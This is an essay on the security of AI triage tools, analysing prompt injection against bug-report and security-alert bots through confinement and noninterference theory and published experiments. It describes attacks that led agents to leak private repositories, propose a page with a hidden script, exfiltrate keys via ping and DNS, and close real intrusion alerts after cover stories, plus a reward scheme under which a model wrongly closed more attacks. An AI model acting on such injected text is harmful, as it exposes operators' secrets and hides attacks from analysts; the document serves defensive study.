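# Sandboxing Language Models or Granting Read Access: Safety and Usefulness in AI Triage Tools

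## What an AI triage tool does and how the text it reads can redirect it

Triage is the first look at an incoming item, to decide what it is, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Software projects triage bug reports, companies triage support tickets and email, and security teams triage monitoring alerts. The work is dull and takes up skilled people's time. In *How we built a software factory*, an August 2026 account of the open-source web framework Astro, Phillips reports that just reproducing the fault in a single bug report can take up to several hours. Astro's maintainers, the people who run the project, gave the job to a chain of language-model agents, and the number of open reports fell from over 200 to about 30.

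An AI triage tool uses a language model to sort, label, route or give a first answer to incoming items. These tools vary widely in how much they do beyond sorting. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, a bug report is filed as an issue, a page with a title, a body and comments. The agent in GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) analyses each new issue, looks through the code and the other issues, picks from seven permitted labels and posts a comment explaining its choice. The support-desk company Zendesk uses a model to predict a ticket's topic, language and mood from the customer's message and write the predictions into fields on the ticket. Ordinary rules then act on those fields. In the examples in Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows*, a billing topic sends the ticket to the billing team, a refund topic triggers an automatic reply with the refund policy, and a very negative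 mood escalates the ticket.

When employees report suspicious emails, the reports become security alerts that somebody has to judge. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent can do this. To triage email, the agent needs permission to read security data and message content, and to manage alerts. It closes an alert itself if it decides that the alert is a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for a human analyst if it decides that the threat is real.

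In all these settings, much of the input is untrusted text, meaning any text the model processes that could have been written by someone outside the control of the operator (whoever sets up and runs the tool). Public bug trackers exist to collect such text. GitHub's agent system has a "lockdown" setting that keeps out contributions from people without permission to change the repository, and GitHub Next names issue triage as one of the rare cases for switching it off. Security alerts can also contain untrusted text. Although the company's own software generates them, an alert about a suspicious command may well include whatever the intruder typed.

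### One stream of tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and produces more tokens that continue the sequence. Chat models work the same way. An application keeps a list of messages, each labeled with a role (the operator's standing instructions, the user, or the model). Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template turns this list into one sequence and inserts special marker tokens where each speaker begins or ends. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers. A model responds to markers only because its training included them.

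In a triage tool, the operator's instructions, the stranger's issue and anything the tool fetches therefore end up in one sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from a model's internal signals, adds that the same layers of the network process all of it. The model has no separate place for text that it should read but not obey.

### Tools and credentials

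A tool is a function the model can ask other software to run, such as one that reads a file, searches issues or posts a comment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the application sends the model the conversation and a list of available functions. The model answers with a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The application's code (or, for a few tools such as web search, the model provider's servers) runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model makes no more requests.

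The model's requests take effect only through ordinary code, which can refuse them. But the code also adds the results, as tokens, to the same sequence as the requests. A bot that searches old issues therefore reads untrusted text from every stranger who wrote one, as well as from the author of the current issue.

The code that carries out a request usually needs a credential, a secret such as a password or an access key that a service accepts as proof of permission. GitHub automatically creates one for each job that runs on its automation service, GitHub Actions, and calls it a token, which is unrelated to the tokens of a language model. This credential covers only the repository that holds the automation, and it expires when the job finishes. An operator who wants a bot to read the organisation's other private repositories has to supply a credential with broader permissions. The service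 checks only the credential, so it cannot distinguish a file request that follows the operator's instructions from one caused by a stranger's text.

### Prompt injection

Text can redirect a model even when nobody intends an attack. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated email client whose model was told not to act on requests inside emails. The researchers asked it to summarise some emails. One, about a team-building event, asked its human recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model carried out the request itself by calling the function that sends email.

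Prompt injection is text in the material being processed that the model treats as instructions, against the operator's intent. The harmless email already fits that description, but most definitions add an adversary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), for example, refers to malicious data that manipulates the model into unauthorised actions. The attacker only needs to be able to write something that the system will later process. The text can also be invisible to people. Microsoft's threat researchers found an injection in public repositories inside an HTML comment. A browser hides the comment when it displays the issue, but the model still receives it in the raw text.

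Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next token and don't enforce a distinction between data and instructions. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using privileges the outsider lacks. Application builders wrap untrusted text in delimiters and attach warnings to it, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large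 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Zverev and colleagues turned the missing boundary into something measurable. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, which they call a probe. The separation score is the average difference between the model's behaviour with the probe among the data and its behaviour with the probe among the instructions:

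sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are, and E averages over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs into one would score zero. To estimate the score, the researchers choose probes whose answers are easy to recognize in the output. For example, the task might be to classify the mood of a business report, while the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Among the probes that a model answers when they are placed in the instructions, the practical score is the share that it leaves unanswered when they are placed in the data. None of the models tested reached high separation, but those models are now old, so the scores are more dated than the definition.

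A chat model improves on plain concatenated text only to the extent that training has taught it to use role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in the markers of five different roles and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell the roles apart. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only what the markers contribute. The researchers then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's markers. The model was identifying these passages by their style rather than their markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data,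 the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Measurements of a network's internals are indirect evidence, and the gardening study used one small open-weight model. But the result is consistent with the email example, and it suggests why a model might treat a bug report as a maintainer's instruction when it is phrased like one.

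An injection can be present without succeeding. If the bot labels a hostile issue correctly and otherwise ignores it, the injection has had no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses this distinction, which matters for interpreting any statistic in this area. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Two defences lower the rate at which injections succeed: filters that look for injections, and training that teaches a model to rank the operator's text above a stranger's. On some published tests, they cut the rate to a few per cent or less, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class both as heuristics that offer no guarantee. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, as David C points out about lists of blocked phrases, and needs only one version that works.

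### The running example

Suppose an organisation owns a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone with an account can open an issue in the public repository, and each new issue starts a bot. The bot labels the issue, sets its priority, finds duplicates, asks for missing details and points to the relevant code.

Most of this exists already. GitHub Next's agent handles labels and looks into the code. The assistant in GitHub's *IssueOps* picks out bug reports that need more information and comments on them with next steps. A workflow GitHub published for maintainers compares each new issue with existing ones and posts links to likely matches. Argo CD's *GitHub Agentics Workflows* describes a bot that closes duplicates.

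| Job | What the bot must read | What it must output |
|---|---|---|
| Label the issue | The issue's title and body; the list of permitted labels | One or more names from the list |
| Set its priority | The issue; the maintainers' definition of each priority level | One value from a fixed scale |
| Find duplicates | The issue; other issues, open and closed | The numbers of matching issues, or "none" |
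| Ask for missing details | The issue; the project's checklist for a good report | A comment to the author, in free text or from stock questions |
| Point to the relevant code | The issue; the source code, perhaps its recent changes | File names and line numbers, usually with a short explanation |

The first two jobs need little beyond the issue itself and end in a choice from a short list, which a few lines of ordinary code can check. The last two tend to end in prose, which is very hard to check. Finding duplicates produces only a number, but it requires reading a lot of text written by strangers.

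The table doesn't mention private repositories. An organisation might still give the bot access to them, for instance because the cause of a public bug is in private code. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a bot that could read an organisation's other repositories, including private ones. It started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and answered in a public comment.

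### Three harms

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list four goals of prompt injection attacks: to run tools without authorization and change a system's state, to extract protected data, to manipulate the model's reasoning or output, or to exhaust its resources. Exhausting resources wastes money, and a time limit prevents most of that waste (GitHub Next's agent stops after five minutes). The other three cause harms that need separate treatment, because a design that prevents one may not prevent the others.

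**Disclosure of private data** happens when the tool passes information to someone not entitled to it. Security engineers call this transfer exfiltration. The workflow that InfoQ describes is the clearest example. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security disclosed the flaw on 7 July 2026, after its researchers had used one crafted issue in a public repository to obtain data from private ones. The bot included the data in its ordinary reply. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had demonstrated a similar attack in May 2025 against agents that access GitHub through its official connector for language models.

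An **unwanted mutation** is a lasting change of state outside the model that the operator did not mean to allow. Labels, comments, commits (saved changes to the code) and sent messages all count as mutations. A triage bot has to make some mutations to be useful, and the harm comes when an outsider chooses them. Microsoft's researchers describe a bot on a copy of a large documentation project that could search and read the files and open a pull request (a proposal to change them). An issue disguised as a feature request led the bot to propose a page containing a hidden script. If a maintainer or an automated process had accepted the proposal, the script would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to test what works. The attack on the coding assistant Cline also began with an issue-triage bot.

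**A false verdict** is an answer in a permitted form that an attacker has caused to be wrong. The attack leaks no secrets, and the bot makes no type of change that the operator had ruled out. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in one telling the tool to approve the application. In the running example, an attacker could plant text in an old issue so that the bot, searching for duplicates, matches a genuine new report to it. If the bot also closes duplicates, the report disappears from the maintainers' list of open issues. The stakes are higher with security alerts. Microsoft's triage agent closes whatever it judges a false alarm, so a phishing email that convinced the agent it was harmless would disappear from the analysts' queue. This is an inference from how the agent works, not a reported incident. Analysts can check the explanation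 that the agent records for each verdict, but that explanation would come from the same misled agent.

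## What complete isolation would mean, and what it would leave unprotected

The most direct way to address all three harms is to cut the model off. A sandbox is an enforced boundary around the model's process that limits its files, network, credentials and tools. Complete isolation is the extreme case, in which nothing the model does can affect anything outside the sandbox. Parts of this isolation take little effort and work well, but no operator can achieve all of it, for a reason computer scientists worked out decades before language models existed.

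### Isolating a process and isolating information

A sandbox is mostly made of ordinary components. A virtual machine separates the model's process from other programs, a restricted file system limits it to the files it needs, a firewall blocks its connections, and withholding credentials prevents it from logging in anywhere. With all four in place, the bot in the running example could not fetch a private repository or contact an attacker's server. It would still have to label the issue, and the label would reveal something about whatever the model had read.

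*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other companies, distinguishes controlling an agent's access to information from controlling what happens to that information afterwards. Sandboxing does the first. The second requires information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks actions that the combined labels forbid.

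In one of the paper's cases, the coding assistant Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file led the assistant to read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged. To find that address, the machine queried DNS, the internet's directory of names, and the query carried the keys to the attacker. Whoever put `ping` on the approved list had presumably thought about what the command does but overlooked that the address could carry data.

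### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service program owned by someone else. The customer has to give the program private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of constraining the program in this way the confinement problem.

In Lampson's terms, the operator of a triage tool is the customer and the model is the service. The stranger who wrote the issue corresponds to the service's owner, because a hijacked model would send the data to that person. Lampson's service may be hostile from the start, while a triage model works against its operator only if an injection succeeds. But operators can't tell in advance which injections will succeed, so they have to plan as if the model were hostile.

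Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, is that "a confined program shall make no calls on any other program". He calls the rule "quite impractical". A program needs the operating system even to read a file or take its turn on the processor, and both can leak information. For example, if the system blocks one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading, a service can signal to its owner by opening and closing files that it can only read.

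Lampson sorts the leaks into three kinds, and a triage bot can have all of them. Storage channels are places where the program can write and someone else can later read, such as a file of notes that the bot keeps from one issue to the next. Legitimate channels are the outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the service's owner has to see, and the bot's equivalents are its labels and comments. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. Lampson's service could vary how heavily it used the machine, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed. The bot could similarly vary how long it takes to label a public issue, which anyone watching can time.

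A bot can avoid storage channels fairly easily by starting a new conversation for every issue and saving nothing. For the other two kinds, Lampson proposes masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For instance, customers can compute their own bill from a published price list, so the program can't influence it. Masking doesn't work for a triage tool, because an operator who determined the label in advance would have no use for the tool.

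Lampson also describes partial protection. If the customer restricts the form of the bill, a leak through it shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits", although eliminating the leak takes much more. Similarly, he suggests that customers who can accept some leakage limit the capacity of covert channels, because closing them completely may be expensive.

### Noninterference

Lampson's note lists channels, and a list can always be incomplete. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, a definition that doesn't mention channels. As Rushby states it in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later sees.

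To make this exact, Rushby models the system as a machine that starts in state s₀ and moves to a new state with each action. Let α be a sequence of actions by everyone who uses the machine, and let a be the next action of some observer, whom he writes as dom(a). The function purge deletes from α every action by a party that the policy forbids to influence that observer. The system is secure if, for every α and every a,

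output( run(s₀, α), a ) = output( run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a )

In words, the observer gets the same result as if the forbidden parties had never done anything. The definition covers labels, bills, file locks and any other channel through which the observer's outputs could differ, including channels that nobody has thought of. (It covers timing only if the model of the machine counts timing as part of the output.)

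In the running example, the definition sets two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first, which protects secrets, is that the contents of the private repositories must not influence anything a stranger can see. A bot with no access to those repositories meets it trivially. The second, which protects the operator's systems from outsiders, is that the stranger's text must not influence the state of the public repository. No triage bot can meet this one, because triage means choosing a label based on what the issue contains.

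Complete isolation would mean both keeping secrets from leaking through a triage tool and keeping untrusted text from having any effect. The first goal is achievable if the tool has no access to secrets, but the second is incompatible with triage.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents built around language models. They proved a version of noninterference for every program written in it, and checked the proof by computer. Because a model's answers are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities of outputs rather than single outputs. It also ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. This omission is common in the field and usually leaks about one bit per run.

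That concession can be dangerous if the runs repeat. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, an earlier research defence, tracked information flow inside a retry loop but did not track the loop itself. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt depended on a secret, so an attacker who could trigger the loop repeatedly could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Rushby's subject is a policy he calls channel control, which is less strict than full separation. His standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The unencrypted side has to influence the network side, or no message would ever leave. The policy allows this only through the encryption unit and through a bypass for the address headers, which the network needs to read. A triage tool could follow the same scheme by letting the stranger's text influence the repository only through a few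 lines of code that accept a permitted label and reject everything else. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the components in the middle must do is a separate problem, and for triage it is most of the problem.

### Do isolation and usefulness exclude each other?

The case against complete isolation fits in three steps:

1. A triage tool is useful only if someone or something acts on its output.
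2. A good output depends on the untrusted text.
3. Therefore, if the tool is useful, the untrusted text affects what happens outside the model.

A completely isolated triage tool would be useless because complete isolation rules out the effect described in the conclusion. This argument is valid, but it remains to be settled whether its premises are true and how significant its conclusion is.

A tool that only advises can still affect what happens, even if a maintainer reads every issue and makes the decision. If the advice changes the decision, or just the order in which the maintainer reads the issues, the text has had an effect through the maintainer. If the maintainer would have decided the same thing at the same time without the advice, the tool has saved no work. Human review can therefore make the effect much smaller, but it can't remove the effect without also removing the benefit.

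The output depends on the untrusted text, with one exception. Some sorting uses facts the stranger doesn't write, such as the age of the account or which customer contract a ticket falls under. Ordinary rules can handle those, so a tool that used nothing else wouldn't need a language model. The jobs in the running example depend on what the text says.

A more interesting objection to this premise is that noninterference counts any influence of the issue on the label as a violation. The operator wants the label to depend on the fault the issue describes but not on any instruction it contains, and a perfect model would meet both conditions. This is a fair criticism of using noninterference as the standard, but it doesn't justify complete isolation. The label's dependence on the described fault is still an effect on the world, and even a model that ignored every instruction would have to accept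 some of what it read as true.

The best reply is to accept the conclusion that the text affects what happens outside, but point out how weak it is. That conclusion is true of both a tool that picks one of two labels and an agent that can run any command on the company's servers. The effect doesn't need to be zero, and operators can limit how large it is, as Lampson's customer does by restricting the form of the bill.

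### Counting the bits

Suppose the bot gives each issue exactly one of eight labels and one of four priorities, and ordinary code rejects anything else. There are 8 × 4 = 32 = 2⁵ possible outcomes, so each issue can leak at most 5 bits. Leaking a 128-bit secret key would take at least 26 issues, because 25 issues carry only 125 bits. The attacker would have to write each issue so that the model encodes a different piece of the key, then read the pieces from the public labels.

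The total depends on details that an operator might not think of as security settings. If the bot may attach one or more of the eight labels, it has 255 × 4 = 1,020 possible outcomes, or just under 10 bits. A duplicate finder that returns one issue number from a tracker of 10,000 issues, or "none", can carry about 13 bits, though its output looks as harmless as a label. A 2,000-character comment using the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard can carry about 13,140 bits.

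| Output for one issue | Possible outcomes | Most bits it can carry | Fewest issues to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight labels and one of four priorities | 32 | 5 | 26 |
| Any non-empty set of the eight labels, and a priority | 1,020 | just under 10 | 13 |
| One duplicate among 10,000 issues, or none | 10,001 | 13.3 | 10 |
| A comment of 2,000 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰⁰ | about 13,140 | 1 |

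A single comment therefore has room for about a hundred such keys. Forcing it to look like normal prose would reduce that number, but at one bit per character the comment could still carry 15 keys.

These are upper limits on the visible outputs. A real model would make encoding mistakes, and the attacker would need more issues to correct them. Twenty-six issues with strange requests might also attract a maintainer's attention, and a limit on how many issues an account can open would slow the attack. But attackers don't always need the whole key. After 20 issues they would have 100 bits, and the remaining 28 leave about 270 million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly if there is a way to test guesses. Timing adds capacity too. If an observer could distinguish 32 delays before the label appears, each issue could leak 10 bits instead of 5. Applying labels only at fixed times would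 remove that channel, much as Lampson proposed slowing down a confined program.

The calculation applies only if the model can see the key. If the key is neither in the text the model receives nor in anything it can fetch, zero bits leak through the label or the comment. Restricting the output is therefore a second line of defence, after withholding secrets from the model.

A bit count is also a poor measure of harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a private repository contains an unfixed vulnerability. If one of the eight labels causes a second program to publish a release, 5 bits is more than enough to trigger it. Lampson's rule for this is that any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. Limiting the output limits how many options an attacker can choose among, but the damage each option can do depends on what the operator has connected to it.

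### A model with no tools and no secrets

Suppose the operator isolates the model completely. The model has no tools and sees nothing private, and code checks that its answer is one of the permitted values. A model that processes untrusted text under these restrictions is called a quarantined model. The bot can't disclose private data, and it can cause only the changes that the permitted values allow. Isolation doesn't reduce the third harm, because the label can still be wrong.

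Lampson wrote that a service can injure its customer in two ways: it may leak, or it may "not perform as advertised". He put the second outside his problem. He had some hope of technical safeguards against leaks, but saw no general technical solution to bad performance short of certifying the program. He noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, while a customer whose service performs badly at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence. That evidence is less helpful in triage, because people stop looking at what the tool has set aside and so don't see the mistakes there.

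An injection can add very little to what an attacker could do by lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a system in which an isolated model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An injection can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending a real one.

The reasoning doesn't extend to security alerts or to the planted duplicate from the running example. Intruders can't make their activity harmless and still carry out the intrusion, so they can get a verdict of "harmless" only by deception. With the planted duplicate, the attacker's text affects what happens to somebody else's report.

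### Experiments on verdicts

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested almost exactly this situation, with a model that reads security logs but cannot call tools or change anything. Attackers write much of what a log contains, such as the web address requested or the username tried, so they can attack a system and address the model in a single step. For each condition, the researchers generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added an injection to one attacker-controlled field of every malicious entry. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

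Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as benign. Text that claimed to come from someone in authority got 68% of the malicious entries classified as benign. That rate fell to 15% when the researchers marked each field as untrusted data and told the model so, but it was 33% when they also restricted the output to fixed labels. The rates have margins of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the rise is probably real, though the explanation Pandey and Bhujang offer for it is speculative. The result does establish that limiting the form of the answer does not make the answer right. The model has already read the text by the time code checks the label.

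Free-text summaries did worse. Text imitating the structure of the surrounding log corrupted 96% of them, compared with 38% of summaries when the model could only choose among prewritten templates. Most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out or played it down without calling it benign, so a monitor looking for a wrong label would have missed nearly all of them.

In résumé screening, too, applicants write the text that determines their own result. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 150 pairs, each made up of a real job advertisement and a real professional profile, and had them rate each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if hidden text raised the candidate's rating. The hidden text was a direct instruction, a list of keywords, invented work experience, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed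 the requirements.

Results varied widely between models, and the amount of reasoning seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5 raised the category in about 91% of cases at minimal reasoning. GPT-5 mini did so in about 95% of cases at minimal reasoning and 17% to 26% at high reasoning, depending on the text's position in the profile. Adding one sentence that told the model to reject cheats roughly halved GPT-5's rate. In the study's overall comparison, the extra sentence lowered attack success by 10.1 percentage points but raised wrongful rejections by 12.5. Mu and colleagues also trained a model to point out foreign instructions, and combining the two methods lowered attack success by 26.3 points.

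Those experiments show what is possible, while *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what applicants actually do. It found hidden injected text in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained only hidden skills, experience and similar content, with no instructions. Some dated from 2019, when the target was presumably keyword software. The study didn't measure whether the attempts worked, so the number of applicants who gained from them is unknown. The paper also mentions a 2025 case in which scientists used injections to influence peer review of their papers.

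Injected text is harder for filters to detect when it contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which had injected text. Two detectors found 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no injected text. The researchers' own methods worked much better because they compared the text with what a person sees on the page. That comparison helps only when the attacker hides text, so a false statement in plain view would pass.

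Some manipulation also becomes less effective as more people use it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested self-promotional text that added no qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when applicants were about equally good and few used it, but the advantage collapsed when many used it. This makes sense for rankings, where one applicant can rise only if another falls. An alert queue has no similar protection, because the model judges each alert separately and there may be only one attacker.

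The most informative study for newer models is a single-author simulation, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale built an artificial company network with 26 types of attack and had language models decide which alerts analysts would see. As in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, plain instructions planted in the logs hardly worked. They changed one verdict by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, and none by the larger Gemini 4.

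Canale then let an automated attacker write text into fields it legitimately controlled and retry after seeing only the verdict. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any injection. Of the remaining 27, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without injection. The attacker got 4 of the other 24 (17%) closed on the first attempt and no more in the next three. These samples are small.

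The texts that worked were cover stories, which gave an innocent reason for the suspicious activity, such as approved maintenance. Canale had told the models to treat every field as data, and a cover story is data. Cover stories therefore differ from the injections that most defences address. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would be immune to injected commands but could still be misled by a false explanation.

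### What a wrong verdict costs

A needless escalation wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. A suppressed alert lets an intruder continue until something else reveals the intrusion, and in the meantime the queue looks clean. A wrongly dismissed vulnerability report leaves the flaw in the product and its users exposed until someone else reports or exploits it. The original reporter may not try again, because they have reason to think the project already knows.

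Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack, having an analyst review it costs r, and missing an attack costs M. Closing the alert without review has an expected cost of p × M, so it makes sense only when p is below r/M. If missing an attack costs a thousand times as much as a review, the model should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is under 0.1%. An injection or a cover story lowers the model's estimate of p without changing the real p.

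This trade-off is easy to get wrong. Canale trained a small model with a reward of +1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending one to an analyst, −1 for closing an attack and +0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected reward is (1 − p) − p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever p is under 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. In six training runs, that figure rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale considers the reward a likely cause but could not test that directly.

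Even without an attacker, the models in Canale's simulation removed 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, along with about 90% of the false alarms they were meant to remove. Taking most of the important decisions away from the models helped. In the design Canale recommends, fixed rules send rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the rest only when its stated confidence is high. Over three simulated periods, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and the model's decisions determined the outcome for only 25. Gemini 4 lost none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods it lost four. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this design and failed every time, largely because each attack had raised a second alert that the attacker couldn't reach.

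Operators can also require better reasons for dismissing an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that gives the final verdict on an alert. According to the instructions, an alert judged false may get no further human review, and a missed attack is substantially worse than a needless escalation. To dismiss an alert, the model needs evidence of a benign explanation for the activity, unless the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. It can't dismiss an alert just because it failed to find other signs of an attack.

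This standard is sensible, but an intruder can invent an innocent explanation as a cover story. If the intruder's text cites an approved maintenance job, a model can expose the lie by looking for the job in a record that the intruder can't write to. A completely isolated model can't read that record, so it has only the intruder's text to go on.

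## What triage loses when the model cannot look things up

Depending on the job, a triage model might need to look up a maintenance record, the project's other issues, the source code, or the logs from around the time of an alert, though some jobs need none of these.

An isolated model can still receive more than the item it is triaging. Before the model starts, ordinary code can fetch the list of permitted labels, or the five most similar issues, and put them in the prompt. The model can't look up anything else once it has started. Isolation therefore works for a job only if the item's text is enough or someone can know in advance what else to supply.

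The best evidence would come from testing the same model on the same task with and without the extra material, but such comparisons are scarce. Scores from different studies are a poor substitute because, according to the review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), research on triage often lacks standard task definitions, metrics and reference answers.

### Labels, priorities and missing details

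Simple labelling is the triage task that comes closest to needing only the issue's text. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of software that connects models to tools, includes a prompt for sorting GitHub issues into bugs, feature requests and questions. The prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by the new issue's title and description. No recent study seems to have tested whether access to the code would improve labels this simple, and for most issues it's hard to see what it would add.

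An issue report's text is less likely to be enough when the label depends on the cause of the problem. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) tested six models on 428 issue reports. People had labelled each report as a bug in the project itself, a bug caused by something outside the project, or not a bug. Working from prompts alone, the models misclassified 50.6% of the bugs with an outside cause, their worst result for any class. They often gave the right label at first and then changed it. A user who sees a crash can rarely tell whether the project or a library it depends on is at fault, so the report may not contain the answer. The study tried to improve the results with expert guidance but did not give the models the code, so how much a lookup would help here is still unknown.

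Priority can also depend on facts that the reporter doesn't have. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested how well ten models could rate bugs in EDK II, an open-source firmware project, as low, medium or high priority. A build failure counts as high only if it blocks every configuration for all users, but a reporter may know only that their own build fails. The most accurate model rated 67% of 75 issues correctly, whereas answering "medium" every time would have been right for 43%. That model had also seen the priorities of the project's other recent issues. *TianoForge* didn't test the models without those examples, so it is unclear how much the issue text alone contributed.

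The operator can put the project's checklist in the prompt, so isolation should make the model only slightly worse at asking for missing details. No controlled comparison seems to exist for this job either.

### Duplicates

Nobody needs an experiment to show that finding duplicates requires the other issues, but the model doesn't have to do the searching. In the system that Siavash and colleagues built, ordinary code ranks the other issues twice, once by similarity of meaning and once by shared words. It then gives each issue i a combined score:

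score(i) = 1 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 1 / (60 + rank by words)

An issue ranked tenth in both rankings scores 0.029, higher than the 0.023 for an issue ranked first in one and hundredth in the other. The model receives the five highest-scoring issues and decides whether the new report has the same root cause as any of them.

This design makes the model depend on the search, so it never sees a true match that ranks sixth. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because the 75 issues contained only two confirmed pairs of duplicates. The researchers also found those pairs by checking the issues that models flagged, so they would not have counted a pair that every model missed.

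### Finding the faulty code

Models can appear to find faults without reading any code. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, 2025) gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best model got 76% right on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

The best models did much worse on popular projects outside that set, getting only a little over half right. On 75 tasks from C# projects, accuracy ranged from 20% to 36%, and it fell to between 6% and 25% when the researchers left out issues that contained file paths or import statements. They conclude that the high scores partly reflect memorised training data.

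Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for memory more directly. They revealed the description of each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without any of the code, and had experts check whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model tested clearly produced such details on more than 65% of the issues.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents access to disguised code. They reworded the issues, rearranged and rewrote some of the code, and changed its names (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), without changing how the programs behaved. The agents solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer issues. They also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones went into exploring the repository. The disguise didn't lower the success rate on issues newer than the models, which suggests that it had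 made the code less familiar rather than the tasks harder.

A model is unlikely to have memorised a company's private code, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how an isolated bot would perform on it. The gain from reading the code is harder to estimate, because no one seems to have tested the same models on the same issues with and without access to it.

Read access alone doesn't solve the problem. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs that leading systems failed to fix even though the correct fix had probably been in their training data. In 16 of them, the systems failed to find the faulty code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports on a test in which general coding agents usually found the right file, which is already useful for triage, but covered only 14% to 19% of the lines that mattered.

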